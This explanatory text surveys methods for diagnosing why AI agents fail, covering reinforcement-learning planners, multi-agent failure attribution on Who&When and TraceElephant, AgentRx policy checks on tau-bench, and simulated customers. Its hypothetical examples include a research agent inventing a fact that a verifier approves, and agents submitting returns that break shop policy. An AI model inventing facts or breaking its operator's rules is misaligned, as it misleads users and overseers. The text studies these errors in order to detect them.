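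The planner can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world or its rewards. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator and checks where they lead. It estimates the distance to the goal to choose the length of a sequence, and it backs up when it reaches an unsafe state. If it finds no plan, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, to confirm that none exists. AIProbe classifies a failure as an agent error if the planner solved the task and as an environment error if no plan exists.

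Mehta and colleagues tested agents in five domains: aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), three agents that must cover three landmarks without colliding, a two-legged walking robot, the game Flappy Bird, and the lava grid. Besides the ordinary agent, they built versions with a missing feature, a faulty reward, or both. For example, one version in the lava grid couldn't observe lava, and another received no penalty for stepping into it. The table omits the walking robot and gives averages over ten sets of 10,000 tasks.

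| Domain | Feasible tasks | Infeasible tasks | Agent errors, ordinary agent | Missing feature | Faulty reward | Both defects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

The ordinary lava agent failed 68% of its tasks, but every task it failed was impossible, so it made no agent errors. It would look terrible judged by success rate alone, yet training could not raise that rate. The defective versions also failed about two thirds of the possible tasks.

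In the aircraft domain, the defective agents made fewer errors than the ordinary one. Mehta and colleagues found that the defects made the aircraft fly faster and cover more distance, which happened to avoid collisions. The comparison is shaky, though, because the table lists 263 agent errors, while elsewhere the paper reports only about 54 failures in total for the ordinary agent.

Finding a plan proves that a task is feasible, but failing to find one proves it infeasible only if the search was exhaustive. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so their feasibility is unknown. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search labelled 817 Flappy Bird tasks infeasible, while breadth-first search alone could establish this for only 20. AIProbe's search samples action sequences up to a limited depth, so some of the 817 may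 have solutions it missed.

The walking robot is missing from the table because the same actions sometimes lead to different results in its simulator, and the planner can't handle that. AIProbe detected about 7,880 failures of the ordinary robot in 10,000 tasks but couldn't attribute them to a cause.

Even a correct plan can make the agent look more at fault than it is. The planner can try one door in the simulator, fall into a trap, back up and try the other, while an agent that can't see the trap gets only one attempt. AIProbe would classify the agent's failure as an agent error, and by design it doesn't identify whether the cause was a blind spot, a bad reward or some other defect.

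### Impossible tasks for language-model agents

A benchmark may score a run as a failure because the task is broken or the checker is wrong. People often assume that tasks are feasible and verdicts correct, because no planner can search through everything a language-model agent might type or click. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had failed in 122 of them. Seven runs had a broken task, such as one about the battery percentage of a virtual machine that reported no battery. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker had wrongly rejected the result. The other five were unclear.

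The failure verdicts were wrong 15.3% of the time, although people also found these causes hard to judge. Two groups of human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.59 on 104 of the runs, which were chosen to include every disagreement between two language-model judges. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's 150 verdicts and 13 of the other's.

Faulty checkers also affect coding agents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed in a well-known set of software bugs. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks,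 but that figure depends on its accuracy. On one coding benchmark, it found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers had identified independently, and 58% of its findings matched one of theirs. Some of its other findings may also be right, since the maintainers' list was incomplete.

A reference solution can replace the planner. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a generated task only if a reference solution passes the checker and doing nothing fails it. The reference solution passed in all nine audited environments where every tested agent failed, so their failure doesn't show that a task is impossible. But a reference solution can rely on information that the agent lacks. In 220 of 1,451 rounds of task construction, a reviewing model found that the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task.

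Huang and colleagues then test each proposed explanation of a failure on "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. If an agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer. They count an error as a behaviour of the agent if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. Of 119 explanations tested, 16.8% met this standard. The error recurred less often for 21.8% and never for 40.3%, and the other 21.0% had too few siblings to judge.

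This test can easily mistake a slip for a lasting defect, because the error needs to occur only once in several attempts at a sibling. With three attempts at each of three siblings, a random error that the agent makes in one attempt out of five would still meet the standard about 48% of the time.

An agent can also be at fault on an impossible task if it fails to notice that it should stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three language models on solvable tasks, then removed the tools that all their successful runs had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 were infeasible. They told nine models to judge feasibility first and stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9%. AIProbe's rule would attribute all these failures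 to the environment.

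## Teams of language-model agents: who made the mistake, and when

AIProbe assigns a failure either to the agent or to its environment. When several agents work on one task, each is part of the others' environment, so a diagnosis has to identify both the agent that made the mistake and the step where it happened.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films shared by two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists, overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and counted the film below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five, although the correct answer was six. The web agent had done its job properly, and the final answer only repeated the count from step 16.

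This run comes from Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by 127 teams of language-model agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their runs have 5 to 10 steps. The remaining team, Magentic-One, is hand-built. Its orchestrator plans the work and directs specialists, such as one that browses the web and one that reads files. Magentic-One produced the other 58 runs, which have 5 to 130 steps.

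### The earliest decisive error

Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t of a failed run. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the result τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the change turns failure into success:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

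If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one is labeled. In the film example, correcting either the comparison at step 16 or the final answer at step 19 would make the run succeed, so the label is step 16.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends heavily on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this is taken literally, the adjustment would also repair unrelated later mistakes, so even a harmless early slip would count as decisive because the run succeeds once it is corrected. If the agents can instead still make mistakes after the correction, a run with two independent fatal mistakes may have no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other in place.

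The annotators worked from a looser guideline, which was to first pick the agent that made the most serious mistake and then pick one of that agent's steps. If a planner made a small but fatal mistake at step 3 and the web agent made a glaring one at step 9, annotators following the guideline could choose step 9 even though the answer under the formal definition could be step 3.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run. When a web agent failed to find the needed information, for instance, they had to visit the sites to see whether it was there. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work.

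### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and identifies both. In the step-by-step method, it reads the trace from the beginning, adding one step at a time, and checks whether the newest step contains an error, stopping at the first one it finds. In binary search, it reads the whole trace and judges which half contains the decisive mistake, then repeats the process on that half alone until one step is left.

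The methods differ in how much text they read. For a 50-step trace, all at once reads 50 steps. Step by step rereads the trace so far each time a step is added, so if it stops at step 30 it has read 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps. Binary search reads 50 steps, then 25, then about 13, and so on, for a total of about 100. On the Magentic-One traces, all at once used about 17,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on average, step by step about 88,000, and binary search about 35,000.

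Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice, because it discards the other half of the trace. The judge therefore has to choose correctly at every halving. If each choice has an 80% chance of being right, the five halvings needed for a 32-step trace have a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of all being right. The longest trace in Who&When has 130 steps and needs up to eight halvings, which lowers the chance to 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%. For a 50% chance on that trace, the judge would have to be right about 92% of the time at each halving.

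Errors also compound in the step-by-step method, because the judge has to approve every sound step before it reaches the mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will approve 29 in a row only 23% of the time.

These are the 2025 results with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent when the judge was given the correct answer to the task, then when it was not.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
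|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

The study's headline accuracies are 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. No single method achieved both, because the first is an average of four all-at-once results in the table and the second is an average of four step-by-step results. On Magentic-One, the best step accuracy without the answer was 8.77%, or about five correct runs. The same method scored 7.02% with the answer, one fewer correct run. Elsewhere, providing the answer usually helped, most of all when binary search was used to identify the agent.

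All at once was the best method for identifying the agent at fault, probably because the judge could compare all the agents' contributions. But on the short traces, it identified the right step less often than random guessing would. It did better on the long traces when near misses counted, picking a step within five of the labeled one 43.1% of the time, more often than either of the other methods.

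Totals across runs were more reliable than diagnoses of individual runs. All three methods correctly identified the web agent as the member of Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often. A developer with many failed runs could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even from a judge that often misdiagnoses single runs.

### Newer judges

Much of the improvement since then has come from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When traces, using plain prompts. Step accuracy was between 43% and 52% on the assembled teams and between 25% and 39% on Magentic-One. Each Magentic-One run counted for about 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking of the five models is not very reliable, but all of them scored far higher than GPT-4o did in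 2025.

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognize the mistaken step from the internal activations of seven small open models. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the assembled teams, step accuracy was 14.3% with the best prompt and 47.6% with the probe. They conclude that the models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. This may be partly true, but the probe was trained on labelled traces and the prompted model wasn't, so the probe could also have learned where annotators tend to place errors.

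### Following an error from agent to agent

Even a strong model has difficulty reading a team's trace. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) point out in *CoLFA* that steps belonging to the same piece of work are interleaved with other agents' steps. The same content also recurs in many messages, sometimes paraphrased or altered, and one of those alterations may be the mistake.

The judge also has to distinguish the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team's answer repeated the mistake. The judge can't tell from that agent's message alone who made the mistake, because the same message would have been a faithful report if the program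 had returned Quincy instead of Braintree.

Several methods from 2026 therefore reconstruct how information moved through the run before choosing which step to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which finds the step where the failure appears, then traces backward to collect the earlier steps whose output fed into it. A language model then goes forward through these steps and marks where a deviation entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it.

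A separate branch looks for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. Each branch proposes up to two candidate steps. For each one, the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether repairing it would have saved the run.

EMFA used GPT-4o, as the 2025 study did, and had no access to the correct answer. Its step accuracy was 32.8% on Magentic-One and 50.0% on the assembled teams. When the model proposed candidates directly, without either branch, these scores fell to 19.0% and 29.4%, so the reconstruction accounts for much of the gain.

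However, some of the gain may be specific to this dataset. EMFA includes rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, and these rules may partly reflect how the dataset's annotators tend to assign blame. EMFA also did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that its prompts suit GPT-4o better than other models.

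Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first builds a graph of the whole run. Some links come from the team's conventions, such as the link between a request and its result, while others show that a later step used an earlier value or conclusion. DeFA splits long traces into segments, and the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. It marks suspicious steps, works out where their content came from and what it affected, and compares the candidates. In the film example, the graph linked steps 12, 16 and 19. Comparing the retrieved table with the second agent's interpretation of it revealed the mistake at step 16.

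With GLM-5.2, DeFA reached a step accuracy of 52.7% on all 184 runs, against 43.5% for the best of seven other methods using the same model. The lead was similar with two other models. Deng and colleagues then removed the links that show how errors spread, but kept the same candidates and the text of their steps. Accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links helped the model choose between candidates as well as find them. The correct step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so the final comparison could not have picked it in the remaining sixth.

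BLADE focuses on handoffs, the points where one step uses information from another. It relies on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options. Jev estimates which earlier step each step depends on. BLADE then selects up to two likely sources and has Jev classify how the later step used them. The agent may have used the source faithfully, misread it, adopted it without checking, repeated an error already in it, or corrected such an error. Jev then uses these findings to choose the decisive step, which may be one that the findings didn't flag.

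On Magentic-One, BLADE raised Jev's step accuracy from 24.1% to 31.0%, but plain binary search with Jev also scored 31.0%. On the assembled teams, BLADE raised accuracy from 50.0% to 54.0%, for a combined gain of nine correct runs out of 184. When Guo and colleagues attached the findings to the wrong pairs of steps, the gain fell from nine runs to four. Correct findings therefore beat scrambled ones by only five runs on Who&When.

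### Which scores can be compared

EMFA, DeFA and BLADE all work without the correct answer and were tested on the complete dataset. The table below compares them with two simpler baselines. The last column averages the results for the two kinds of team, weighted by their number of runs.

| Method | Judge | Step, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, all 184 runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binary search, 2025 | GPT-4o | 6.9% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
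| All at once | Jev | 24.1% | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% | 44.6% |
| BLADE | Jev | 31.0% | 54.0% | 46.7% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

Step accuracy has risen in a year from about one run in seven to about one in two. The ranking of the three newest methods is less certain because they use different judges and, with 184 runs, each score could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction.

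The same baseline can also score very differently in different tests. All at once scored 41.8% with Jev, but only 17.9% when Deng and colleagues ran it with GLM-5.2. Counting answers that were one step off as correct raised the GLM-5.2 score to 46.7%, but raised the score of the best competing method, ErrorProbe, only from 43.5% to 51.6%. GLM-5.2 probably often found the right passage but gave a step number that was off by one, perhaps because it counted from one when the labels count from zero. Jev picks a step from a list, so it doesn't have to count. A method that keeps track of step numbers can therefore appear better at diagnosis than it is.

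Luo and colleagues' CoLFA isn't in the table because its judge receives the correct answer on Who&When. It is interesting mainly because it uses few tokens. It keeps every step by the agent that gave the final answer, follows handoffs back to the steps that supplied that agent, and replaces repeated text with references. The judge then identifies the mistaken step in a single call. In tests with two judges on Who&When and a set of longer runs, CoLFA was 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than the best of ten other methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. Some of the benefit of modelling dependencies may therefore come from giving the judge less irrelevant text.

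A trained model can also learn these relations directly. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) combines the representation of each step with those of its neighbours and of the agent that took it. After training on labelled traces, the model identified the right step in 63.3% of runs, though on a different dataset, TracerTraj. BLADE and DeFA likewise score up to about 81% on parts of Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with planted errors, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the wording of a single step can reveal such errors.

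### The agent that should have caught it

Teams often include an agent that checks the others' work, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 8 and a verifier approves it at step 10. Under Who&When's definition, the research agent made the decisive error, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

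Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would name the verifier. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, labels the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t\* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

At step 8 the run could still succeed, because the verifier was supposed to catch invented facts, but that chance was lost at step 10. A developer may want to fix both agents, but a diagnostic method can name only one, and the same answer would be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

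Taken literally, this condition would rarely hold before the end of a run, since a later agent could still happen to notice the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore consider which agent was responsible for checking and correcting the error. That responsibility depends on the agents' instructions, which a trace doesn't always include.

### What the log leaves out

Who&When mostly records what the agents produced and doesn't contain the exact instructions and messages that each agent received. In the film example, the second agent might have received a copy of the ranking without the row for *Demon Slayer*. Its output would look the same, but whatever passed on the incomplete table would have made the mistake.

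TraceElephant records agents' inputs as well as their outputs. It contains 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent teams, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Each trace includes the full context given to the acting agent, its output, any tool results, and metadata about the team's design and configuration.

Chen and colleagues then measured the effect of removing parts of this information. The judge, GPT-4o, received the correct answer or the test results. In the agentic method, it could look up the inputs and outputs of individual steps as needed instead of reading everything at once.

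| Information available | Agent, all at once | Step, all at once | Agent, agentic | Step, agentic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues found that full traces raised step accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, a relative improvement of up to 76%, but the judge still named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. The inputs mattered more than the metadata, and missing information lowered step accuracy proportionally more than agent accuracy. The agentic method's step accuracy was 30.3% with the correct answer and 26.1% without it. With the answer, rerunning parts of the run to test up to three candidate steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

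In 2025, the step-by-step method was the best of the three original methods at identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On TraceElephant, however, it scored 16.7%, against 28.1% for the all-at-once method. Chen and colleagues suggest that TraceElephant's traces, which are longer because they include full inputs, are too long for the judge to use effectively when it rereads them at every step. The ranking of the three methods evidently depends on the traces and the judge.

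Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When and concluded that at least 21% of its failures, or about 39 runs, can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone. Even an excellent judge would partly have to guess on those runs. Their labels may also be doubtful if the original annotators worked from the same incomplete logs.

More complete traces don't remove the delay between a mistake and its effects. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Late errors often leave direct evidence, such as a mismatch with a web page. An early error, such as a poor division of the task, can look reasonable until the steps that depend on it fail.

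## Agents that serve users: checking each step against the rules

Early mistakes should be easier to spot in customer-service agents than in teams of agents. Customer-service agents have to follow a written policy, so a reader can check a step against it without waiting for the step's consequences. But the customer knows the goal and may reveal it only piece by piece.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents. The agent can look up and change records in the database of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions or, if only one of these is possible, do whichever saves more money. A run succeeds if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages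 contain the required information. A run can therefore pass even if the agent broke a rule, for instance by making a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

### A refund conversation, step by step

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Microsoft Research that turns rules into checks on individual steps. AgentRx takes as input a failed trace, the descriptions of the agent's tools and, if there is one, the policy. It looks for the first unrecoverable failure, which is the earliest failure in the chain of causes that the agent doesn't recover from.

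Suppose a shop accepts one return request per order. The order must have arrived, the customer must confirm the return, and the agent must list all the items to be returned before submitting the request. At step 1, a customer asks to return a kettle. At step 2, the agent looks up the order, which has arrived and contains a kettle for $40 and a toaster for $30. At step 3, it offers to refund $40 for the kettle and asks for confirmation. At step 4, the customer agrees and asks to return the toaster too. At step 5, the agent submits a request for the kettle alone, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "return requested". At step 6, it submits a second request, for the toaster, which the tool rejects. At step 7, it tells the customer that the shop can't take the toaster back. GPT-4o made much the same mistake in τ-bench when it exchanged only one of the two items a customer wanted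 to exchange, although the policy allowed only one exchange request.

AgentRx first converts the trace into a standard format. A language model then writes constraints of two kinds. Global constraints, Cᴳ, come from the tool descriptions and the policy, and the model writes them once. Dynamic constraints, Cᴰ(k), come from the task and the trace so far, and the model writes new ones at each step k. The constraints available at step k are

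C(k) = Cᴳ ∪ Cᴰ(k).

Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies to a step, and an assertion, which must hold if it does. For the refund, a global constraint might have the guard "this step calls the return tool" and the assertion "the order's status is 'delivered'". After step 4, a dynamic constraint could require the request to include both the kettle and the toaster. Ordinary code can check the status and the item numbers, but a language model has to judge whether the customer's reply counts as confirmation.

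AgentRx skips the constraints on returns for the first four steps because they don't apply there. At step 5, the order has arrived and the customer has agreed, but the request leaves out the toaster. AgentRx logs this violation, with the customer's message and the list of items in the request as evidence. At step 6, it logs another violation because the order's status is no longer "delivered".

A judge then reads the task, the trace, the log and a checklist of questions about each category of failure. It picks the first step whose violation explains why the run failed. That is step 5, since the rejection at step 6 resulted from it. The agent understood the goal and had the information it needed but broke a rule, so the category is an adherence failure. The judge may also overrule the log, because the language model can write a bad constraint.

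AgentRx's labels, like TraceElephant's, can differ from those in Who&When. In one Magentic-One run, a web agent failed to get a document at step 3, and Who&When labels that step. AgentRx instead labels step 33, where a different agent, better suited to handling files, tried to open a file that didn't exist. Correcting step 3 might also have saved the run.

### Nine categories and 170 runs

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the method, describes 115 failed runs from three settings. The current dataset has 170. Of these, 39 come from τ-bench's retail tasks, 44 are Magentic-One runs from Who&When, and 42 are by Flash, a system of agents that investigates incidents in cloud services. The other 45 come from Who&When and MAST, another collection of failures by teams of agents.

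Annotators first marked every failure in a trace, then identified the unrecoverable one. They developed nine failure categories from the first three settings and applied them unchanged to the 45 added runs. The table shows how often each category occurred in τ-bench, and how often the judge recognized it with the checklist alone and with both the checklist and the log.

| Category | What happened | Share of τ-bench failures | Correct, checklist only | Correct, with log |
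|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required step or added an unplanned one | 20.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Invention of new information | It made up, altered or left out facts | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid invocation | It called a tool with missing or malformed inputs | 0% | – | – |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It misread a result | 20.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
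| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information it needed | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | No tool could do what the user asked | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety rule or access restriction blocked it | 0% | – | – |
| System failure | A tool or connection was down | 2.6% | 0% | 66.7% |

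The log helped most when the agent had misread a tool's output or the user's goal. (The improvement for system failures comes from a single run, judged three times.) But under-specified intent was the most common category, with 13 of the 39 runs, and the judge never recognized it.

### How much the log helps

In the next table, the plain judge sees the trace and the categories, and the full method adds the checklist and the log. For each measure, the best variant is the version of AgentRx that scored highest. GPT-5 wrote the constraints and acted as the judge, and the scores are averages over three attempts.

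| Setting | Median steps | Step, plain judge | Step, full method | Step, best variant | Category, plain judge | Category, full method | Category, best variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 42.4% | 46.2% |
| Added runs | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

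On τ-bench, the full method found the right step in about four more runs out of 39 and the right category in about six more. On Flash, it didn't improve step accuracy, and the best variant used the checklist without the log. Barke and colleagues report the best variants as AgentRx's results. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose the variants using the same runs they scored.

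The size of the gain also depends on whether it is absolute or relative. Microsoft announced gains of 23.6% for locating the failure and 22.9% for naming its cause, compared with prompting a model directly. It described the first as absolute, meaning percentage points, and didn't specify the second. In the current results, the gains over the plain judge are smaller. Even with the best variants, they reach at most 12.8 points for steps and 16.2 for categories, both on τ-bench. The paper now reports average gains of 75% in step accuracy over the method from Who&When and 30% in category accuracy over the plain judge. Both are relative, so the increase in category accuracy from 30.8% to 47.0% on τ-bench counts as a gain of 53%.

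With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the full method raised step accuracy on τ-bench from 29.1% to 34.2% but did not improve it on Magentic-One. Unlike τ-bench, Magentic-One and Flash have no written policy, so their constraints can come only from the tool descriptions and the trace. That may explain part of the difference, although Magentic-One's traces also contain over three times as much text.

A true violation can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. The judge instead blamed a safety block at step 51, which did happen, but only after the orchestrator's mistake. The log also adds to the cost of a diagnosis, which was about $0.05 with the plain judge and $0.18 with a cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once.

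### The customer's part in a failure

In the kitchen experiment, the observer knew which dish each cook was trying to make, but a customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants. Suppose the customer had first mentioned the toaster after step 5. The request for the kettle would have matched everything the customer had said so far. The agent's mistake would have been failing to ask whether there was anything else to return, an omission that leaves little evidence in a trace. A judge could also call this an adherence failure, since the policy required the agent to collect all the items first. Overlaps like this may be one reason the judge never chose under-specified intent correctly.

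A customer can also repair the agent's mistake, so whether an error is recoverable depends partly on the customer. At step 3, the agent offered to return only the kettle, but the customer corrected this at step 4, while all the items could still go in a single request. If the customer had been less attentive, the omission might have been unrecoverable.

The customer may also cause the failure. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act out τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty.

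| Source of the failure | With people | With simulated customers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

A developer who tested only with simulated customers would probably focus too much on the agent's execution and too little on misunderstandings. None of AgentRx's nine categories covers customer mistakes. The closest is under-specified intent. The judge can also write its own label under an "inconclusive" option, which it is instructed to use sparingly.

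These percentages depend heavily on what one expects of an agent. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, they attributed four to the simulated customer's instruction and the other 36 to the agent. In some of those 36, the customer approved a bad suggestion without checking it. Yao and colleagues argue that customers differ in skill and knowledge, and that agents should be able to handle this.

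The errors an agent makes also depend on the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o took the right action with wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. Tests with simulated customers were also a less reliable guide to the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

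### Errors by simulated customers and judges

Simulated customers don't always follow their instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks in telecoms, air travel, retail and banking, varying only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions.

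The simulated customers' most common fault was revealing information too early, such as a name and phone number that the agent hadn't asked for. This lowered the success rate by only 4.3 points on average, but the agent also made about one fewer tool call in successful runs, so the test was easier. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did. The agent can't detect this without checking the phone's state, and a diagnosis that blames the agent would be at least partly unfair.

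A language model wrote and applied the criteria for the simulated customers' behaviour, and it missed some faults. In 54 telecom runs, the customer failed to take a required action, but 23 of these runs still passed every criterion.

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) checked their simulated customers by hand and found errors in 6% to 12% of cases. They also varied the customer's expertise separately from the task. The expert gave clear, complete answers, while the non-expert was vague and left things out. On a set of easy airline tasks, an agent using Mistral Nemo met 87% of its subgoals on average with the expert and 49% with the non-expert. Most other agents also did worse with the non-expert, but GPT-4o did slightly better.

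The judge can contradict itself, so Chong and colleagues had it assess each subgoal several times. If z(j) is the share of readings in which the judge counts subgoal j as met, and there are n subgoals, then

expected progress = Σ z(j) / n, and variance = Σ z(j)(1 − z(j)) / n².

Suppose a task has five subgoals. The judge always counts three as met, always counts one as missed, and counts the last as met half the time. Expected progress is 3.5/5, or 70%, and the variance is 0.25/25 = 0.01. All of the variance comes from the last subgoal, so a person could review that one first. But a judge with zero variance is only consistent, and may be making the same mistake every time.

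### Allowed actions that serve the customer badly

Suppose the customer agreed to return the kettle only because it was the wrong colour, and would have preferred to exchange it. The agent could process the refund without misreading any tool output or breaking any rule, so a check against the policy would find nothing wrong, even though the customer now has to buy another kettle.

In a similar τ-bench run, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. GPT-4o suggested the wrong lamp, the customer approved it, and the exchange went through. AgentRx might catch this, because its dynamic constraints can draw on the customer's stated preferences as well as the policy. It could not check the kettle this way if the customer never mentioned the colour.

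Chong and colleagues check whether the agent achieved subgoals, such as cancelling a particular reservation, instead of whether it broke rules. This can reveal that an agent followed the policy but didn't do what the customer wanted. However, someone has to write down the customer's goal in advance, which is possible in a benchmark but rarely with real customers. Their judge is also given only the trace, so it can't check whether the database changed unless the trace shows it.

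Real people often disagree with τ-bench's scoring of whether a run failed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act out 165 of its retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The participants judged that the agent succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs τ-bench scored as successes.

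The participants weren't always right, since they were playing a role and couldn't see the database. A customer might leave satisfied without knowing that the agent had refunded the wrong amount. Some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring rules are also faulty. Still, a method that diagnoses only the runs that failed τ-bench would never examine those that passed but that the customer found unsatisfactory.

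## Sorting the errors in a trace into kinds

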